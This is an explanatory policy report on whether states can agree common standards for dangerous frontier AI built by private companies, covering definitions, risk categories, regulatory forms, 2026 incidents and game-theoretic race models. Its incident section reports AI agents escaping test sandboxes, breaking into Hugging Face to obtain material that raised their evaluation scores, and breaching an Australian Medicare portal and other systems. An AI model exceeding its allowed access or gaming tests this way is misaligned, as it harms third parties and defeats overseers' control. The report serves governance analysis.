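# Common international standards for regulating dangerous AI systems built by private companies

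## The question and its terms

Common international standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are the same or equivalent requirements that several governments place on companies that build AI systems. Most proposals concern a small class of very capable general-purpose systems. A few private companies in a few countries build nearly all of these systems, and the harm from their misuse or failure could spread beyond the company's home country. Some researchers conclude that every state has an interest in constraining these companies and that this interest could support common rules, but whether it can is still an open question.

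### Who and what the rules would cover

A jurisdiction is a sovereign state, a part of one or a union of several that can make and enforce rules for companies within its reach. This report uses "jurisdiction" instead of "state" because California and the European Union both regulate AI developers, though neither is a sovereign state.

A private developer is a company that trains and controls an AI system. A company with ties to a state, such as one that sells to an army or takes public money, is still a private developer. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) drew nearly the same line in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They defined civilian AI as all AI except what developers build "under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes such as the military. They started with civilian AI partly because private industry produced most of the leading models, whereas nuclear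 weapons and the internet began in state programmes.

A frontier AI system is a general-purpose system at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Two measures of this are in use, and the first is capability itself. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, defines the frontier this way and sets no fixed threshold for size or training. The EU's AI Act also uses a relative definition. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) quotes the Act's definition of "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

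The other measure is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. California's law on frontier models, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A developer can estimate that number before training starts, but it is only a proxy for what the model can do. Regulators care about capability, which nobody knows for certain until the model has been built and tested. The law requires a yearly review of its definitions, which must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a developer's own proposal for legislation, combines a capability test with thresholds for revenue and spending.

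A dangerous AI system is one that could cause large-scale harm to a society through misuse or through loss of human control. Trager and colleagues included this in their definition of frontier AI, but it is better to keep the two terms separate, because a model does not become safer when newer models overtake it. The threshold for large-scale harm depends on the jurisdiction. California sets it at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The EU definition has no numerical threshold and refers to effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

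### Four dangers

Four dangers recur in policy documents. The following cases illustrate them, but only the third has happened as described.

- Cyberattack: a criminal group has a model search hospital software for flaws, write the code to exploit them and attack hundreds of hospitals at once.
- Biological and chemical weapons: a person with no laboratory training gets from a model the step-by-step help that once required an expert accomplice.
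- Mass manipulation: before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, as Qiao and colleagues recount, a deepfake video circulated with the false claim that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn.
- Loss of control: a model copies itself to computers that its developer does not run, and keeps working after the developer has tried to shut it down.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names these same four as risks that its signatories must assess, with radiological and nuclear weapons added to the second. Chinese documents list nearly the same risks. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the Beijing-based group Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, adopts "red lines" for cyber offence, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory assessed models in seven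 risk areas: cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, scheming, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between systems. The last four are more or less parts of loss of control. The laboratory's newer report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), covers all of these areas except collusion and the biological and chemical risks.

California's definition of catastrophic risk does not fully match the EU code's. It leaves out manipulation, and it counts a cyberattack only where the model acts without meaningful human oversight, while the EU code also counts help to human attackers. Two jurisdictions can therefore both list "cyber" but cover different events.

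### How a model crosses a border

The leading developers are mainly in the United States and China. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), part of a comparison of companies' safety practices, covers eight of them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI are American, Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner, and DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are Chinese. Where leading developers are based can change. Trager and colleagues reproduced a count of significant machine-learning systems for 2022 that included 16 from the United States, 8 from the United Kingdom and only 3 from China.

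AI models are used far beyond the countries where their developers are based, and they reach users abroad in several ways. The most common is paid access, in which the model stays on the developer's servers and customers abroad send it requests over the internet. With paid access, the developer can watch for abuse, refuse a customer or withdraw the model, and its home government can order it to do any of these.

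A developer can also publish the weights, the trained numerical parameters that make the model work. Anyone can then download this open-weight model, run it and alter it. Tse and colleagues call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can never close a model once it is open. Users can remove the safeguards with further training and share the altered copy. The largest open models take a lot of computing power and skill to run, so Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of frontier open models to come mostly from well-resourced actors.

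Theft has much the same result without the developer's consent. A model is a digital file, so a thief can copy it over a network or onto an ordinary storage device. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories of the EU code commit to protecting their models against theft, except for models less capable than one whose weights are already public. The exemption presumably exists because protecting a model achieves little when anyone can download a more capable one.

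Lastly, a model running in one country can act in another. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little human intervention, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Such an agent can break into a computer abroad. This is no longer hypothetical. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has investigated the behaviour of agents in a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts models.

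### Four things people call "standards"

A good deal of confusion comes from the word "standard", which people apply to at least four kinds of document.

In engineering, a "standard" means a technical specification. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, define a standard as a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that gives rules or guidelines for repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, use this narrow sense and note that other scholars extend the term to rules from industry groups and open-source communities. Technical specifications are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

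A legal duty is a requirement that a regulator can punish a company for ignoring. A voluntary commitment is a company's own promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, found that 12 companies published or updated such promises about frontier risks in 2025, and that most AI risk management was still voluntary. A political declaration is a joint statement by governments that may shape later law but puts no duty on any company.

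These can turn into one another. Roberts and Ziosi point out that when a statute refers to a technical specification, the specification in effect becomes a legal obligation. In the EU, a company that follows certain European standards will be presumed to comply with the AI Act. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the California statute as an attempt to make years of voluntary corporate promises enforceable. The EU code of practice falls between a voluntary commitment and a legal obligation. Companies choose whether to sign it, but they do so to show that they meet mandatory duties, and adhering to it is not conclusive proof that they do.

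Here, a common standard means a requirement on developers that several jurisdictions apply in the same or an equivalent form, as a legal duty or something with the same force. Governments might build one from specifications, promises and declarations, which are not common standards themselves.

### Four degrees of commonality

"Common" can also have a range of meanings. For example, a rule might require companies to test a model before release for how much it would help someone trying to make biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a possible test in which novices attempt simulated versions of the core steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and testers measure how much the model raises the success rate.

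Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 100 novices succeed without the model and 25 of 100 succeed with it. The model has added 15 percentage points, or multiplied the success rate by 2.5. The trial measures this increase, but a regulator has to decide how large an increase is too much. There are also choices about how to run the tests. Under the EU code's appendix on testing, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, testers should match the skill of realistic misusers in drawing out what the model can do. Developers should give them, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. The appendix treats 20 working days as a suitable minimum for most tests.

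Under parallel rules, each country makes these choices alone. For example, Country A might forbid releasing a model that raises the success rate by more than 10 percentage points, while Country B forbids releasing one that more than triples it. Both countries have "a bioweapons test", but the same model with the same result could be illegal in A and legal in B.

Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its own rule but accepts a pass from the other. The developer now takes its results to B, passes, and sells in A as well. A recognition agreement is therefore only as strict as its laxest member, unless the members first make sure their rules are equivalent. California's law has a small, one-way version of this safeguard. The state may let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by complying with a federal rule instead, if that rule is substantially equivalent or stricter.

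With harmonisation, A and B adopt the same trial and limit, but two regulators still apply them. One may repeat the trial while the other accepts the company's reported result without checking it.

An international authority would deal with that last gap, either by running the trials itself or by checking that national regulators run them properly. Trager and colleagues propose the second approach, with a body that certifies states and leaves national regulators to oversee the companies. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, outlines a looser organisation that would set norms, help states implement them and possibly monitor compliance.

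Harmonising rules doesn't determine how strict they are. States could harmonise on a weak limit, or keep separate rules that are all strict. They can also harmonise one rule and differ on everything else. Trager and colleagues reject "one-size-fits-all" regulation and ask only for minimum standards on threats to public safety, leaving matters such as privacy to national values.

### The argument in five premises

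The case for common standards can now be set out in steps.

1. AI systems that private companies build could gravely harm any society, including societies far from the developer.
2. Each state therefore gains if rules constrain developers everywhere.
3. For each state, this gain outweighs what it gets by leaving its own developers free.
4. States can agree on what to require of developers.
5. States can check that developers in other jurisdictions comply.

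If all five hold, states have good reason to adopt common standards and the means to make them work.

The step from the first premise to the second depends on the border crossings described above. Ho and colleagues argue that because people can use AI products from abroad, and because accidents and misuse have effects abroad, national regulation may fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts it. A state that wants to be safe then has to care about other countries' rules.

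Premises 2 and 3 are easy to confuse, but the distinction is important because only premise 3 gives a government a reason to bind its own companies. A government could fully accept premise 2 and still want strict rules for every company in the world except its own. A state with no leading developer gives up little by binding its own companies, so premise 3 mostly concerns the few states that have one, above all the United States and China.

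The last two premises are about ability, and they can fail even if countries sincerely want common standards. Countries A and B might both want the bioweapons test but never agree on whether 15 points is too many. Or they might agree, but A might have no way to find out whether anyone in B ran the trial.

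## What every state stands to lose

According to the first two premises, AI systems could seriously harm any society, so every state benefits from rules on developers in every country. Whether that is right depends on what states want to protect.

A state's most basic interest is the safety of its population. Someone who makes a biological weapon with an AI model's help threatens that safety directly, even from another country, because disease spreads across borders.

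States also need their infrastructure to work. Banks, medical records and power grids run on software, and much of the world uses the same software. Most of the world's servers run on the Linux kernel, for example, so a model that can find flaws in it endangers a hospital in Peru as much as a bank in Germany. This is probably the best reason to think the first premise holds for any society, not just a few rich ones.

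Every state also stands to lose some of its authority. A government normally decides who may own explosives or work with dangerous pathogens on its territory. If a foreign company builds a comparably dangerous AI system and chooses the customers itself, the government has no say in who uses it.

All of these involve protection from harm that starts abroad. A government can inspect, license and fine companies within its reach, but with a developer elsewhere it has to rely on that developer's own government or on the company's goodwill. Two episodes from 2026 show this in practice.

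### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the preceding weeks the model had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

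One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In the Linux kernel, the model combined several flaws to turn ordinary user access into complete control of the machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance, and the maintainers of all three programs have since fixed them.

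Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. All eleven partners are headquartered in the United States. By June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations. In October it set up three tiers of access for security professionals who qualify.

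The company made these choices itself. It was in talks with American officials about the model's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities", and an American export-control order of June 2026 showed that the US government could overrule the company, a power other governments did not have.

Keeping the model from the public probably made those governments safer, and a repair to Linux protects every country that installs it. But a government in Nairobi or Jakarta had no right to have its tax system scanned before attackers got similar tools, and it could not check how well Anthropic guarded the model. It had reason to worry about security, since *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) reported on 22 April that the company was investigating a claim that outsiders had gained access through one of its vendors.

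Anthropic also expected such capabilities to spread soon, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". If so, one company's caution protects other states only until a less careful developer catches up. A state would therefore gain from rules that bind every developer able to build such a model, which supports the second premise.

The case fits the premise only partly, because every government would like to keep a tool like this away from criminals, but many would also like to have it themselves. Anthropic itself argued that the United States and its allies must keep "a decisive lead" in AI.

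### The intrusions of 2026

With Mythos Preview, the fear was that people would misuse a model. A few months later it emerged that models had been breaking into outside systems without anyone asking them to.

The most recent intrusion was the first to become public. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced an unusually automated attack in which AI agents carried out thousands of actions over a weekend and moved through its internal systems. It reported the attack to local police without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack.

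Booth (2026) describes the incident in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models ran in an isolated environment, with limited access to one internal service for downloading approved programs. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, used it to get into other OpenAI systems, and from there reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to the test, so they broke into it and took information that raised their scores.

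The news prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. On 30 July, it disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. *Claude AI breaches three firms during tests* (Moyo, 2026) traces the incidents back to April. The models were doing exercises that required them to break into a practice target. They were told the environment was sealed, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. Neither Anthropic nor the three organisations noticed at the time, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*.

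OpenAI's own review found that a government was among the victims. In June, an experimental model meant only for internal use was asked to find how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, but it had trouble getting the figures. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the model then found a way into the non-public part of a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. There it ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but it did not reach individual patients' records.

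The review also found activity at three other Australian bodies. At Victoria's health department, agents used an exposed access key to query a reporting system. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model obtained configuration data and logs through a public mapping tool. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents failed to get past access controls, and the statistics they downloaded appear to have been public.

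Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to show who knew about the Medicare breach and when:

- 19 June: the agent breaks into the portal.
- 12 August: by this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
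- 11 September: the agency's staff find the email in a daily sweep of the inbox.
- 15 September: they confirm that the flaw exists.
- 19 September: the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public four days later, while in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) dates the intrusion to 18 July, but the tabled documents and OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) put it in June.

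OpenAI took nearly twelve weeks to tell any part of the Australian government about the incident, including about four weeks after its own security team had recorded it. Even then, Australia depended on the company for the facts. OpenAI's first email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its public statement at the end of September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Ministers were not confident that they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September.

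The law did little to help. Booth notes that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face attack. California requires reports only of incidents that risk crossing its threshold for large-scale harm, and New York's threshold uses the same figures. The EU's AI Office began to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported in October that lawyers disagreed about whether the AI Act covered the intrusions. In early December the EU was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

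None of these intrusions did grave harm. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the Medicare data "not particularly sensitive" and said it had not been heavily protected. As evidence for the first premise, the intrusions show more about how harm could cross borders than about how severe it could be. A model that its developer has not released can break into another country's government systems, and months can pass before the victim finds out. Mythos Preview is the evidence on severity, at least for cyberattacks, because flaws of the kind it found exist in the software that hospitals and power grids use. The two cases have little to do with biological weapons or mass manipulation. They also fall short of the worst fears about loss of control, because none of the agents is known to have kept running after its developer tried to stop it.

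### Which rules need to be international

Not every rule about AI has to be international, even when the danger crosses borders. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) tried to identify which rules benefit more from international cooperation, using four factors that give states a reason to cooperate.

Every state can suffer cross-border externalities, which are harms caused by decisions made in another jurisdiction. OpenAI, a Californian company, decided how tightly to seal its test environments, and part of the resulting harm fell on Australia. California's legislators answer to Californians and have little reason to consider harm to Australia.

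Regulatory arbitrage weakens strict rules. If one country demands months of testing before release, a company may move its work to a country that doesn't. The stricter country then loses the investment and may be no safer.

States also differ in their capacity to govern AI, and some cannot test a model or investigate an incident. Australia has an AI safety institute and a round-the-clock cybersecurity centre at Services Australia, but its government still needed OpenAI's help to understand what had happened, and most states have fewer specialists than Australia.

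The remaining factor is interoperability, or how well different countries' rules and technical systems work together. A digital label that marks an image as AI-made is of little use in another country if phones and websites there cannot read it.

Dennis and colleagues applied these factors to nine policy areas and found strong benefits from cooperation in five:

- oversight of the companies that provide computing power
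- content provenance, meaning ways to show where a picture or text came from
- model evaluations
- incident monitoring
- risk management protocols

They found lower or mixed benefits in data privacy, data provenance (records of where training data came from), chip distribution and bias mitigation.

The Australian case has since strengthened the paper's November 2024 finding on incident monitoring. OpenAI held the records and Australia had the damaged system, so neither could have handled the incident well alone.

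States also have to weigh the drawbacks of cooperation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists some: less national sovereignty, less experimentation with different rules, long negotiations, and less freedom to adapt rules to local institutions. These drawbacks could easily outweigh the benefit of a common rule on privacy or bias. The second premise is therefore much more plausible for rules on testing dangerous models and reporting incidents than for AI regulation in general.

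### Hard cases

Even for this smaller set of rules, it is a strong claim that *every* state gains. Some states have reasons to disagree.

Most states have no AI developers, but they still have an interest in preventing all four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation and loss of control.

These states could lose access to useful models if the rules are strict. Albanese, as quoted in Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026), wanted to "seize the benefit whilst mitigating the risks", and a standard that kept useful models out of Australia would defeat the first half of that aim. But a common standard could also improve access, because, as Ho and colleagues point out, developers may refuse to export to countries with inconsistent or unsuitable rules. The United Nations University (UNU) suggests that developers keep "governance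 passports", auditable records of how they trained and tested a model, as a condition of entering a market. A small regulator could then check a record instead of running the tests itself.

**A state that uses AI for its own cyberattacks** will not want a rule that stops its agencies from breaking into a rival's networks this way. If it also spreads propaganda abroad, it will be wary of rules on manipulation. Anthropic names China, Iran, North Korea and Russia as sources of state-sponsored attacks, and the United States has a military command for cyber operations.

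Every state has banks and hospitals that run on the same flawed software as everyone else's, so every state has an interest in keeping powerful hacking tools from criminals. States also share an interest in preventing biological and chemical attacks and in keeping AI agents under control. A standard for private developers could serve these interests without binding state agencies, for example by requiring companies to check who their customers are.

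Theft is more awkward. A state that steals models wants its own developers to be secure and everyone else's to be careless.

**A state may doubt that loss of control is possible.** *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that experts disagree about how likely or how near such scenarios are. A state with these doubts can still share an interest in preventing the other three dangers, because none of them requires a model to escape control.

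Every state also has reason to worry about the milder AI failures that have already happened. A government that finds it absurd that an AI system could overpower humanity can still object when one breaks into a health portal. Secure test environments, monitoring of agents and prompt reports when something goes wrong are precautions against both.

A government that doubts an accident will happen can still have reason to support a rule against it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government sees a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an accident that would cost its country $100 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so a rule that removed the risk would be worth paying up to that amount each year. The same government could reasonably reject a more expensive measure, such as a halt to the training of new models.

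A small state might profit as a haven by offering weak rules to attract developers, much as some countries offer low taxes. Lancieri's *AI regulation* draws attention to this kind of strategy, in which countries and companies use regulation to protect their interests in international competition.

Suppose hosting developers earns the haven $1 billion a year, and its weak rules add $50 billion a year to the world's expected losses. If one-thousandth of those losses fall on the haven, its share is $50 million a year. Strict rules everywhere would save it that $50 million, so the second premise holds for it. But it would lose the $1 billion from hosting, which is twenty times as much, so the third premise fails.

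How much a regulatory haven stands to lose depends on the danger. It may care little about attacks on other countries' hospitals or false videos in their elections. But a pandemic from an engineered virus or a severe loss of control over AI could kill its own people, so it shares an interest in preventing both, though it may still hope that other countries will do the work.

### Disagreement about the dangers

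A sceptic can object that emphasising shared interests hides how differently governments see the risks. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists "insufficient consensus on risk perception" among the problems that international governance has to solve. One government may worry most about deepfakes before an election and another about hackers. A third may think that the risks are exaggerated and that its real problem is having too little AI. It could point out that the intrusions of 2026 caused a lot of alarm and little damage. The sceptic would conclude that a common standard will either reflect the fears of the most powerful states or require almost nothing.

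States do not need to rank the dangers in the same order to agree on rules. Suppose one government puts cyberattacks first and biological weapons third, while another puts manipulation first and biological weapons second. Both can support a rule on biological weapons as long as each thinks its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) similarly predicts that practical economic and security incentives will eventually produce a "targeted" consensus.

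A short list of shared dangers could cover biological and chemical weapons in private hands, criminal attacks on critical infrastructure, and AI agents that act outside their developers' control. Most states, including those that run cyberattacks themselves, have reason to want all three prevented, and even a regulatory haven has reason to fear the worst of them. Mass manipulation would probably have to stay off the list, because governments disagree about what counts as manipulation and some practise it.

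This answers the point about ranking fairly well. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about exaggeration, because a government that takes all the dangers lightly will accept only undemanding rules, however short the list. Governments that agree on the list may also disagree about how strict the rules should be. Depending on how high a government ranks cyberattacks, it may want anything from months of testing to a form to fill in.

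Incident reporting is one of the less demanding rules, and governments could support it without agreeing on which AI risks they fear most. *Advancing a Global Framework* proposes internationally recognised categories of AI risk, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's 1-to-7 scale for nuclear events. The Medicare breach would presumably sit near the bottom of an equivalent scale for AI, but a reporting rule that covered even the lowest level could have given Australia a right to hear about it in August.

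## Why a shared interest may not produce shared restraint

According to premise 3, a state gains more from common rules than from leaving its own developers unregulated. This may not be true of a regulatory haven, which can make money by attracting developers who want looser rules. It may also not be true of the states that host the leading developers, because each fears falling behind the other.

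### A model with two states

A small model shows when this fear keeps a shared interest from producing shared restraint. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

Suppose two states each have leading AI developers. Each state decides once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to constrain its developers or leave them free. If both constrain them, each state scores 0. A state that leaves its developers free while its rival constrains its own gains 6 points of wealth and power, and the rival loses 6. If both leave them free, neither gets an advantage. Unconstrained developers also cause harm through accidents and misuse, and this harm affects both states equally because it crosses borders.

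In Case A, each state that leaves its developers free adds 4 points of harm to both states. The first number in each cell is State 1's score and the second is State 2's.

| Case A | State 2 constrains | State 2 leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 constrains | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |
| State 1 leaves free | 2, −10 | −8, −8 |

If State 2 constrains its developers, State 1 scores 0 by constraining its own and 6 − 4 = 2 by leaving them free. If State 2 leaves its developers free, State 1 scores −6 − 4 = −10 by constraining its own and −4 − 4 = −8 by leaving them free. Either way, State 1 does better by 2 points if it leaves its developers free. The same reasoning applies to State 2, so both states leave their developers free and score −8, although both would have scored 0 by constraining them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both would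 be better off if both cooperated.

A promise does not solve this problem, because each state still gains 2 points by breaking it. An agreement has to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 2 points would be enough if every violation were caught and punished, or more than 4 points if the other state caught only half of them.

Case B is the same except that each state that leaves its developers free adds 8 points of harm.

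| Case B | State 2 constrains | State 2 leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 constrains | 0, 0 | −14, −2 |
| State 1 leaves free | −2, −14 | −16, −16 |

Now a state loses 2 points by leaving its developers unconstrained, whatever its rival does, so both states constrain their developers without any agreement. A treaty could still help them share test methods or align their rules, but it would not need penalties or trust.

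The two cases differ in whether the harm a state suffers from its own developers exceeds the advantage of freeing them. Neither state counts the harm to the other. In Case A, freeing one state's developers does 8 points of harm in total for an advantage of 6, but only 4 of the 8 points fall on the state that decides.

Case C changes how the harm arises. If even one state leaves its developers free, every state loses 10 points, and the loss is no larger if a second state does the same.

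| Case C | State 2 constrains | State 2 leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 constrains | 0, 0 | −16, −4 |
| State 1 leaves free | −4, −16 | −10, −10 |

If State 2 constrains its developers, State 1 does best to constrain its own, since 0 is better than −4. If State 2 doesn't, the harm will happen anyway, and State 1 does best to leave its own developers unconstrained, since −10 is better than −16. This is an assurance problem, in which each state prefers to cooperate if and only if it expects the other to.

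Whether State 1 does better by constraining its developers depends on the probability, p, that it assigns to State 2 constraining its own. If State 1 constrains, its average score is −16(1 − p). If it leaves its developers free, its average score is −4p − 10(1 − p). Constraining is better when p is above 0.6. In general, p has to exceed the advantage divided by the harm, which here is 6/10. If the harm were 60, p would only have to exceed 0.1.

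In Case C, an agreement has to give each state good evidence that the other is keeping its word. It needs no penalties, because neither state gains by cheating on a partner that complies.

### Total effort and the weakest link

The economist Scott Barrett distinguishes global public goods that depend on total effort from those that depend on the weakest contributor. This distinction helps to explain why Case C differs from the others. Slowing climate change depends on total effort, because every tonne of carbon dioxide that a country does not emit helps a little, whatever other countries do. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest contributor, because until the last country had stopped the disease's spread, that country could have reinfected the rest.

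Cases A and B are total-effort problems, since each state that constrains its developers removes half of the harm. Case C is a weakest-link problem, in which one state's restraint achieves nothing until the other state also constrains its developers.

The total harm from intrusions like those of 2026 is the sum of what each developer's systems cause, so a government that makes its own developers seal their test environments prevents some of it even if no other government does. But once one developer anywhere has published the weights of a model that can help a novice build a biological weapon, other developers' safeguards protect nobody against that model. Loss of control probably falls between these cases, because one disaster could harm everyone, but the chance of one grows with the number of careless developers.

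Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race between two companies, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company continually chooses how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a steady pace. The risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits depends only on how far the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, so if one company races, the other's caution does not lower the risk.

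Whether the companies race depends on how the risk compares with two cutoffs. Let α be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the top speed of development. If the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race. If it is above (1 − g)α, racing is no longer stable and they keep pace with safety research. Between the two cutoffs, either pattern can last, much as in Case C.

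In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The risk is 0.9, so both companies would prefer to keep pace with safety. But if one company is slightly ahead and expects its rival to race regardless, it earns 0.3448 for each unit of its initial profit rate by racing from the start, compared with 0.3396 by slowing until the rival catches up and then racing. The gain from racing at once is under 2%, but it is enough to keep the race going.

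In the low-risk region, both companies do better if both race than if both hold back, so their situation is not a prisoner's dilemma. No dilemma arises anywhere in the basic model, because joint restraint can last whenever both companies prefer it to a race. Each company can see at once if the other speeds up and can then speed up too. The states in Case A cannot respond this way because they choose only once.

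The dilemma returns when progress is hidden. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between when a company develops a capability and when its rival sees it. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint survives only if the delay is short enough, because a longer delay lets a company that cheats build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Two rivals in Case A might therefore cooperate over time, but only if each quickly learns what the other's developers are doing.

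### How a race multiplies the danger

The models so far show whether rivals race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to show how much faster they go than they would under a common rule. In Gan's model, three AI developers each add to the total risk, so this is a total-effort problem.

The model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer puts a fixed share of its computing power into making its models more capable and 5% into safety, and uses the rest to serve customers. More capable models are more dangerous, both during training and in use, but safety knowledge builds up and reduces the danger.

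A catastrophe at any of the three developers wipes out what all of them have at stake. If no catastrophe occurs, one developer wins a commercial prize, and finishing earlier improves a developer's chance of winning it. A developer that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three are level.

Gan then asks how much one more month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer accepts it. Under a common rule that maximises the developers' joint payoff, the answer is 0.25% a month, which just covers the cost of waiting. (The percentages refer to cumulative hazard, which is close to probability when both are small.) A developer that decides alone has a much higher hurdle:

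hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly loss from waiting, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term is 3 × 0.25% = 0.75%, because each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds. The second is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5%, which reflects the incentive to win the prize. Together they total about 8.3% a month, 33 times the hurdle under the common rule.

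| Scenario | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

If one developer alone cuts its research to 0.06%, its rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. That reduction is 27% of what the common rule achieves. The probability also rises with the number of developers, from 53% with two to 81% with four or five.

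These figures depend on assumptions and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend 50% on research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule still lowers it to 3.8%, but the racing hurdle is only about seven times the common one. The prize accounts for 91% of the problem if Gan removes it first in the calculation, and 39% if Gan removes it second.

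The result also depends on the assumption that delay is useful because safety knowledge grows with time. If it did not grow, slower development would only prolong exposure to dangerous AI systems, and even the common rule would not slow anyone down. People disagree about this assumption in debates over AI policy.

Gan applies the model to voluntary audits. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI committed to internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and leaves each company free to develop as fast as it likes. Gan concludes that the race would continue at the same pace because a head start is worth as much to each developer as before.

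Audits could still lower the risk by making developers work harder on safety. In the model, if every developer raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, the racing developers respond to the safer conditions by putting the remaining 75% of their computing power into capability research. The probability of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to 53.6%, but it would be 4.1% with the same safety share under a common rule.

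A fall of 21 percentage points would be well worth having. The model also leaves out how audits work. An auditor with the power to stop a training run would in effect limit speed, and Gan's objection would then be much weaker. The objection applies best to standards that require developers to test and report but let them continue whatever the tests find.

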